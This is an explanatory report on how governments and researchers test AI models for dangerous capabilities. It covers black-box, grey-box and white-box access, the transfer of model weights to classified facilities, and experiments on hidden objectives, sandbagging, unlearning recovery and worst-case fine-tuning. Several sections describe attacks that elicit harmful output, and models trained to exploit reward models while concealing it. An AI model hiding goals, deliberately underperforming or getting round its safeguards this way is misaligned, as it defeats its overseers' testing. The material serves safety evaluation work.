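# Government access to open-weight and proprietary AI models for safety testing, and the technical and legal means of transferring them securely

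## What government testers do, and the order to build transfer tooling

In government safety testing, a state or someone acting on its behalf examines advanced AI models for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into computer networks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but proprietary models run only on machines the developer controls, so testers need the developer to give them access. The kind of access they get determines much of what they can test.

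In October 2024 President Biden ordered the US nuclear-weapons agency to set up a standing system for bringing open-weight and proprietary AI models into secure government facilities. President Trump rescinded the order in June 2026, but its wording is still useful because it breaks the job into parts.

### The basic terms

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights, the right software and enough specialised chips can run, alter or copy the model. Inference means running a trained model to turn an input into an output. An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer do this remotely. The customer's program sends a request to the developer's servers, which send back the output while the weights stay on those servers.

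An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25, 2024) similarly defines such weights as "widely available, typically through public release". "Open-source" normally means that the developer has also published the training code and a fair account of the training data, under a licence that lets others use and change the whole. Many downloadable models don't meet that standard, though people often call them open-source anyway. For a tester who wants to know what a model can do, the weights are usually the part that matters. A proprietary model has weights that the developer keeps secret, and outsiders normally use it through the developer's API.

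Developers put safeguards on the models they sell. Some are built into the weights through further training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as filters that scan prompts and responses. Safeguards make capability harder to measure, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered. Testers therefore ask for a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to answer without refusing. The ordinary version is still useful for testing how well the safeguards work.

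Governments restrict classified information to people with a security clearance, who may handle it only on approved systems. US officials mark most of it confidential, secret or top secret. Nuclear secrets have their own category, Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret by law from the start, even if no official has marked it, until the government declassifies it or moves it out of the category.

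### The testing bodies

The main civilian tester in the United States is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed again under an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but need not revise older documents. The centre's earlier work therefore still carries the more familiar initials CAISI.

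CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Developers often supplied those models with safeguards reduced or removed.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, manages the country's nuclear weapons. The department's page *AI* describes NNSA as the government's lead for testing frontier models (the most capable ones) for nuclear and radiological risk. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and the security of secret networks. Biden assigned its AI Security Center classified tests of models' ability to assist cyberattacks. By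 October 2026, the center had also been renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, ExecutiveGov reported.

Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, it has also worked jointly with CAISI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, whereas CAISI and UK AISI depend mostly on developers' consent.

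### Why governments want the model itself

Government officials have several reasons for wanting more than the developer's own safety report or the access that comes with an ordinary subscription.

Timing matters because a developer that learns of a danger before release can strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets the model or delay the launch. After release it has fewer options, and almost none with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. NSM-25 gave CAISI 180 days to attempt voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. CAISI was to give developers its findings and any suitable mitigations in time to act on them. Edwards reported that the agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow government evaluators to test models before release and again afterwards.

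Secrecy is another reason to bring the model to the government, particularly for nuclear testing. To find out whether a model could help someone build a bomb, a tester has to ask about the hard steps and know the right answers. Both the questions and the answers may be Restricted Data, and even a list of questions can reveal which steps weapons designers think matter. NNSA staff can't type such questions into a commercial API, because that would send secrets to a company's servers. Either the company has to run a cleared system or the model has to be moved to one.

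In an early case, NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It later described a year of red-teaming, in which NNSA experts tried to draw dangerous output from the model in a secure environment. The company then worked with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic put the filter's accuracy at 96% in preliminary testing and has deployed it on Claude's traffic. The accuracy figure is the company's own, but the case shows that cleared testers' knowledge helped shape a safeguard on a commercial product.

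Classification aside, some tests have to stay private because questions that circulate can end up in training data, and a high score is then weak evidence that the model can solve new problems. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds such tests, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own. Scale had just released 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, so he had an interest in the matter, but his point about leaked questions still holds.

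Governments also want to check developers' claims, because a company that sells a model has reasons to find it safe and can choose what an outside evaluator sees. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both promote independent evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access or drop their evaluations. Checking has also become harder because many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the AP the example of an agent booking a flight. Earlier methods would check only whether the final booking was right. An evaluator who can't see each step may miss a serious mistake along the way.

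The independence of the government's own check depends on the tester, and CAISI's position is weak. The Associated Press reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. On 24 November it released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure how much a model helps a user. The draft offers guidance on method but doesn't replace published test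 results, and without those the public has to take the government's word instead of the company's.

### NSM-25, phrase by phrase

NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, divided testing by secrecy and subject in subsection 3.3. CAISI would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models acting autonomously, while the Energy Department would handle nuclear risk. Other agencies would run classified tests. Any agency that tested a model had to share its results with CAISI within 30 days of finishing, subject to secrecy rules.

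Under paragraph 3.3(f)(iii) of the memorandum, the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, "shall seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risks. The deadline was 120 days, or 21 February 2025. This wording is weaker than in the preceding paragraph, under which the NSA "shall develop" its cyber tests on the same timetable. Everything in the memorandum also depended on Congress providing the money.

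The paragraph then lists what the capability should include, beginning with infrastructure for both "classified and unclassified tests". This requires computers powerful enough to run a frontier model, with at least some of them on a network approved for Restricted Data and for intelligence about threats. Unclassified infrastructure is useful because more people can work on it, and testers can use it to screen a model with questions drawn from public science before the scarce cleared staff spend time on the model.

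NNSA was also to create and regularly update automated evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks that software can give a model and score without a person reading every answer. They make it easy to compare models, but they need updating because they become less useful as models improve or the questions leak.

NNSA also had to develop an interface for "human-led red-teaming" inside the secure facility, since model weights don't come with one. A weapons scientist talking with the model can follow up a half-right answer, rephrase a question or break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. This can reveal problems that the writers of a fixed question set didn't think of.

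The last item is the "technical and legal tooling" for the "rapid and secure transfer" of models to these facilities. The White House did not define "tooling". On a natural reading, the technical half covers the means of packaging a model with the software that runs it, moving it onto a closed network, confirming that nobody has tampered with it, and getting it to work on the government's chips. The legal half would be agreements, prepared in advance, on who may use the model and for what, who pays if it leaks, and what happens to the copy afterwards. Each security check slows the transfer, and the obvious way to get some of both speed and security is to prepare the procedure and the contract beforehand.

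The White House named three kinds of model for transfer, and each brings different trouble:

- The government already owns its own models, but one agency's model may contain another agency's secrets. NSM-25 elsewhere warns of "data spillage", in which a model trained on classified material reveals it on a network where that material may not go.
- Open-weight models need no one's permission beyond the terms of the licence. The work lies in carrying a very large file from the public internet onto a classified network without bringing anything harmful along.
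- Proprietary models need the developer's consent. Nothing in the paragraph compels a company to hand one over, and the company has good reason to hesitate, because a leaked copy could give away its main product.

The memorandum classes a trained model's weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning that anyone else who had them could recreate or use the model's capabilities at much lower cost, and it directs agencies to guard against foreign states acquiring them. The White House was therefore asking for a quick way to transfer the same weights it wanted to protect. These aims are compatible if the receiving facility is at least as well protected as the developer's own, and a developer would want proof of that.

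Two further instructions concern the tests. Within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, the Energy Department had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model "no more than 30 days" after that model became available to NNSA "at an appropriate classification level". The starting point of the count is important. It begins when the model is usable at the right level of secrecy, so weeks of negotiation or of installing software fall outside it. The limit could hold NNSA to a quick evaluation, but it put no pressure on the slower business of getting the model there. Without the transfer tooling, the 30 days might never begin. (Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has a 30-day period as well, but there it is the access that developers are encouraged to give before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).)

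NNSA also had to test each model both without significant modifications and, "as appropriate", with fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) or other changes that could improve its performance. Testing the unmodified model shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from it, while testing the fine-tuned one comes closer to showing what a capable adversary could get after stealing or downloading the weights and training the model on nuclear physics. Testing a fine-tuned model requires deeper access than ordinary use of an API. It also complicates returning the model, because weights fine-tuned on Restricted Data may contain nuclear secrets, and NNSA can't return that copy to a developer that lacks clearance.

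The Energy Department also had to give the President an assessment within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, and every year after that. The assessment had to summarise each evaluation, judge whether the testing methods were good enough and recommend any corrective action, including action needed to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. That last provision would cover a finding that a commercial model is already producing information the law treats as a nuclear secret.

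### The rescission and the public record

Trump ended the order on 5 June 2026 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* called the earlier memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns the nuclear tests or the transfer tooling, which seem to have been dropped because they were part of the same document.

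The public text of NSPM-11 has no replacement for paragraph 3.3(f)(iii). It mainly concerns getting AI into use by soldiers and intelligence officers. It provides for a test range and for exchanges of models between agencies, but does not mention nuclear or radiological risk. The testing methods it calls for are meant to establish whether a system is reliable enough for the government to use, not whether it would help someone else build a weapon. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain more. NNSA's role in nuclear-risk testing also has support outside NSM-25, since its work with Anthropic began six months before Biden signed it.

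All three nuclear deadlines had passed, the last by more than ten months, when Trump rescinded the order. No public record has turned up showing that the Energy Department finished the transfer tooling. This is fairly weak evidence that the tooling was left unfinished, because a classified project could be completed without leaving a public record.

Some of what classified testing would need appears to be in place. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was running reasoning models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Proprietary models can evidently be moved onto an NNSA machine, though the announced purpose was research, not safety testing. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA has since authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted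 data, built with Amazon Web Services. That environment supports the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for speeding up science with AI, and the article does not mention testing models for danger. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 allow tests in classified environments, which covers some of the legal side.

Each of these could have come from a one-off negotiation. Biden asked for a procedure and a set of contracts that would also work for the next model and the next company, and the public evidence doesn't show whether NNSA has them.

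## Levels of access and what each allows a tester to do

NSM-25 required NNSA to test each model both as it stood and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. To test a model as it stands, a tester only has to send prompts and read the replies. Fine-tuning requires a way to change the model, and other tests require seeing its internal calculations. Researchers usually sort these arrangements into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, terms borrowed from software testing.

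### Three levels of access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines levels of access for the kind of testing that governments do. It starts from the scheme in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and adds a list of what a developer could let a tester do at each level.

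A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each one, it calculates a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Activations are the intermediate numbers it calculates. Gradients measure how a small change to a weight, an activation or an input would affect the result.

Charnock and colleagues draw the lines as follows:

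- With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and see its outputs, but can't look inside. The developer may also provide a helpful-only version, snapshots from earlier in training, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) and a switch to turn off the filters on prompts and replies.
- With grey-box access, the tester also gets a limited view of the internals, such as logits, token probabilities and some activations. The tester can see how the filters respond, change how the model picks tokens and fine-tune the model on examples of their own.
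- With white-box access, the tester can view and change all the activations, use gradients and examine the filters separately from the model. The tester can also fine-tune with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error during training.

A tester can do white-box testing without holding a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. In their list of techniques, this permits every test that full white-box access does. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) treats it as a separate level of access. A government can therefore negotiate how deeply it may test a model separately from who holds the weights.

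### Where the definitions differ

A tester may also want material that isn't part of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation, logs and company records. It is independent of the other levels. A tester could read a developer's incident logs without being able to prompt the model, or hold the weights and know almost nothing about how the developer produced them.

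Brundage and colleagues also put helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in this category, but Charnock and colleagues don't. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, produced a third version with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adapts the Charnock levels for private evaluators of closed models and also changes some of the boundaries between them.

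| What the tester gets | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Black-box | Outside-the-box | Not listed |
| Raw chain of thought | Black-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's own examples | Grey-box | Outside-the-box | Grey-box |
| Full training data | Counted separately, as information | Outside-the-box | White-box |

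Papers define white-box access differently. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure but typically not the data.

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Charnock and colleagues seem to ask how much of the model's interior a tester can see or control, and a helpful-only model reveals no more of its interior than an ordinary one. Brundage and colleagues seem more concerned with what a developer has to supply beyond the system under test. Both approaches are reasonable, but in a published evaluation, a list of what the developer permitted is much more useful than the phrase "grey-box access" alone, which leaves unclear whether the tester could fine-tune the model or read its reasoning.

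### The tests at each level

Black-box access is enough for fixed question sets, agent tasks and manual red-teaming. It also allows some automated attacks. A program can repeatedly rewrite a prompt, keeping the rewrites that work better, or a tester can develop an attack on an open-weight model and try it on the closed one. With the extra model versions and switches that Charnock and colleagues list, a tester can put the same chemistry question to the ordinary and helpful-only models, with the filters on and off, and work out which safeguard blocked the answer. The chain of thought may show whether the model refused, misunderstood the question or didn't know the answer.

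The main weakness of black-box testing is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on what they think to ask. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, which could be almost any string of text.

Grey-box access helps a tester see whether changes to a prompt are bringing it closer to working. Suppose a tester rewords a prompt and the model refuses both versions. Token probabilities might show that the chance of its starting to comply rose from 0.01% to 1%, so the rewording helped. A black-box tester would see only two refusals. Filter scores can similarly show how close a prompt came to being blocked. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI details of this kind about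 their safeguards.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. A tester might train the model on examples of compliance to remove its refusals, or on material about the subject of the test. Access to activations lets the tester build a probe, a small classifier trained to detect internal signs of behavior such as deliberate underperformance.

With white-box access, a tester can use gradients throughout the search for a prompt that elicits a chosen harmful answer. They calculate which changes to the prompt would most increase the answer's probability, make one and repeat the process. A latent-space attack alters the model's activations instead of the prompt. It can expose a weakness before anyone has found a prompt that exploits it, but a success doesn't prove that a user could do the same, because there may be no prompt that produces those activations. Testers can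 also trace which internal features contribute to an answer, then suppress or amplify them to check their effect. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Outside-the-box material helps a tester choose tests and interpret the results. For instance, a tester with access to the training data can check whether it contains the test questions. Records of the developer's own tests can show where the developer looked for problems and what it left out.

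### A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers

Rare behaviour shows how much the type of access can matter. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in every 10,000 tries, on average. The chance that *n* answers will all be harmless is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.9999ⁿ. After 1,000 answers the tester has had only about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour, and after 10,000 answers about 63%. For a 95% chance, 0.9999ⁿ has to fall to 0.05:

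n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Observing a behaviour once still gives a poor estimate of how often it occurs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say that reliably estimating the probability of an event with a chance of about one in 100,000 takes around a million samples. Such low rates matter for a popular product. The paper cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and at that volume a behaviour that occurred once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

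Real users also send different prompts, and some are much more likely than others to produce a dangerous answer. If the chances of a dangerous answer to each prompt are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and finds that much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts. A tester who draws 30,000 answers to one prompt may therefore miss the danger because other prompts are more likely to produce it.

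Token probabilities offer a shortcut when the tester can specify the exact answer. The tester multiplies the probability of the answer's first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If a five-token answer has probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, its overall chance is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues did this for a fixed sentence about making chlorine gas, using a single pass through the model. The interface must return the probability of any token the tester names. If it lists only the few most likely tokens, those of a rare answer may be missing.

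This doesn't work for an open-ended behaviour such as "gives useful instructions for making the gas", because many wordings would count and the tester would have to find them all and add up their chances. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that even the old and tiny GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens. If a model reasons before it answers, the chance of an answer also depends on that reasoning. The tester can calculate the chance after one chain of thought but would have to average over many.

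Sampling therefore remains necessary, but access to the internals can reduce the computation it requires. Liu and colleagues start many answers at once, pause them at intervals, and use activations to judge which are most likely to turn harmful. They then continue more copies of those answers and drop some of the rest. They weight each surviving answer in the final count so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimate.

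Another method, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects the count for the change. Yang and colleagues report that this has cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with a probability of around one in 10,000. A similar reduction here would bring 30,000 samples down to between 1,500 and 3,000. Yang and colleagues' own method changes the weights instead, and did over 800 times better than plain sampling on some events rarer than one in ten million. However, they tested it on small models and chose events whose true rates they could check, so it may not do as well on a frontier model and a vaguer behaviour.

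Testers also have to decide which answers are dangerous. Reading 30,000 answers by hand would take too long, so they use software, but its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If three of the 30,000 answers are dangerous and the software wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the tester will get about 30 false alarms.

### Time, information and compute

Agents take much longer to test. If each sample is a task that takes an hour, a tester needs 30,000 hours of running time to look for one rare behaviour in one task. That means running about 45 copies of the agent continuously for four weeks, or nearly 180 copies for one week. Testers with the same model access can therefore run very different tests, depending on how much time and how many computers they have.

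Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to run existing question sets and do basic red-teaming, but leaves little time to design a new test, build software for an agent task or repeat a failed run. But with a longer window, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the tester with results for an older version.

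The other part of their scheme is information about the model, which they divide into training data, the setup in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. For example, if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) forbids advice on chemistry, the model's failure to answer a chemistry question reveals little about what it knows. Developers can disclose their test results in full or just confirm a point about them. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This gave some reassurance but didn't let METR examine those results.

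Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days for testing. Developers can mix the levels. A tester who is short of time can use token probabilities to get a firmer result from fewer samples. But more access of one kind doesn't always make up for less of another. For example, a backdoor may remain very hard to find through black-box access even if the tester has the whole training dataset.

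Testers also face mundane obstacles. Brundage and colleagues list severe limits on the number of queries, API faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who switch to a weaker or compressed version of a model when their servers are busy. Some developers update the model partway through an evaluation. If that happens after 15,000 of 30,000 planned samples, the tester ends up with half the intended sample for each of two models, possibly without knowing it.

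Finally, developers can influence whether and when an evaluator publishes findings based on non-public information. This affects whether outsiders can learn from the findings or check them, even if it doesn't affect what the evaluator discovers.

### Cases that fit the levels badly

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a separate version on its servers, and the customer sends prompts to that version. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access, even if the tester never sees a token probability or an activation. Casper and colleagues would class fine-tuning as a white-box technique.

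How much control the developer keeps matters more than the label. If the developer screens the uploaded examples, a tester can't train the model on the dangerous material that the test requires, which is why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning. The developer may also choose the training method, so a model that still fails might lack the ability or might just need better training. For nuclear tests, the servers would also need clearance for Restricted Data. API fine-tuning is still well worth testing when ordinary customers have it, because the tester can try what a malicious customer could do.

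Under the Charnock scheme, access to a helpful-only model without its internals counts as black-box access. For measuring capability, though, it can be more useful than the ordinary model's token probabilities, which may mostly reflect how that model refuses. The tester has to trust that the two versions are otherwise equivalent, since the training that removes refusals could also affect ability. Giving both versions difficult but harmless questions is a partial check, although it won't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Fine-tuning the model or examining its activations would help with that.

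A tester who holds the weights but has none of the developer's tools or documents can run every white-box test as often as their own computers allow, and nobody can change the model partway through. But the weights don't include the system prompt, the separate filters or the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can greatly change performance even when the model stays the same. With a proprietary model, the tester may need the developer's software to run it at all, and could lose much of a short test window getting it to work. This tester has the deepest level of model access but less than the minimum level of information, so a low score may only reflect a worse setup than the developer would have used.

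## What deeper access has found that shallower access missed

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams looked for a goal that Anthropic researchers had hidden in a language model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API, and it failed.

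The hidden goal concerned reward models, which developers use during training to score a language model's answers. The researchers trained their model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal what it was doing. The model also exploited flaws that this later training had left out, which suggested it had learned a general aim of getting high scores.

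The result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show that the weights made the difference. The successful teams read the model's activations, tried prompts designed to expose problems and searched the training data. Of these methods, only reading activations requires access to the model's internals. The training data was also unusually informative because it included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, the researchers would have needed one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but only an API. With so few teams, chance could also have affected the result. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team.

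### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues had made the general argument for deeper access in 2024. Much of it concerns what a black-box test can prove. One harmful answer shows that a model can give such answers, but getting none is much weaker evidence that it can't, since nobody can try every prompt. Looking inside the model might support a firmer conclusion. For example, if a probe can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. The probe's failure is stronger evidence of this than a large number of even-handed replies.

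They also noted that some of the most effective attacks at the time on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, came from white-box work on open-weight models.

Casper and colleagues surveyed earlier research, though, and didn't run their own comparison. Gradient attacks succeeded most clearly in image recognition, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. Text is harder to attack this way because a prompt has to consist of whole tokens, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

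*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, puts more weight on the advantages of black-box testing. The same method works on any model, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, which isn't guaranteed when a test alters the model's activations. But the paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, not the ideal, and leaves open when a tester needs more. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tests justify the extra access, and experiments can help settle that.

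### A larger search for hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the hidden-goal experiment. They trained copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations, and in others by training on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

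An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the set-ups it also had an extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any was right. The agent never had the training data, so the experiment shows what tools for reading or changing activations can add without that data.

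The best tools didn't use activations at all. They let the agent prompt the model in unusual ways, with the help of another model that wrote a varied batch of prompts:

| What the agent had | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
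| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with some models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned the behaviour from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

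White-box tools helped in some cases but not in others. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Using chat alone, the agent found this in only one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, it succeeded eight times, because the features pointed to AI governance and the agent then asked about it. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded 15 times. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it revealed the behaviour by inventing users from Anthropic.

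Some of the weakness lay in the agent. In one case the sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming competitions, which were close to the hidden behaviour of cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Altering a model to be more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults instilled by this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than faults that develop during ordinary training. Their main results also come from a single base model.

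The experiment weakens the case that access to the weights explains the 2025 result, but it doesn't show that an ordinary API is enough. A commercial chat service may not let customers write the user's turn or leave the chat format, so the developer may have to make an exception. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

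### Recovering knowledge that a developer tried to remove

The case for deeper access is stronger when testers change the model as well as examine it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They applied eight unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge of one subject, in this case biology with potential for misuse, without damaging the model's other abilities. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

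They then tried to get the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five worked through the prompt alone, while the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The original model had scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would get about 25%. These are the scores for the best version from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
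|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting left nearly all the knowledge it targeted in the model, but a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that it had worked almost perfectly. The one method that held up well against tampering also impaired the model's ability to write fluently, so it was not a real solution.

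Che and colleagues recovered the knowledge using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model the subject from scratch.

The researchers also tested whether tampering could help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody had tried yet, which matters for proprietary models whose users can't fine-tune them. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. UK AISI then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the research team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Testers could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate cautiously what a clever prompt might achieve.

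However, the estimate can be much too cautious. Fine-tuning brought the rerouted model up to 66%, but the best prompt found reached only 28%, and there may be none that does much better. All the models also came from one small base model. In another experiment on nine models, most trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts. But with so few models, Che and colleagues found no clear sign that those most vulnerable to tampering were also the most vulnerable to prompts.

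### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried something similar on a much more capable model before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger, 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

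The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

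The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's proprietary o3 model on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest.

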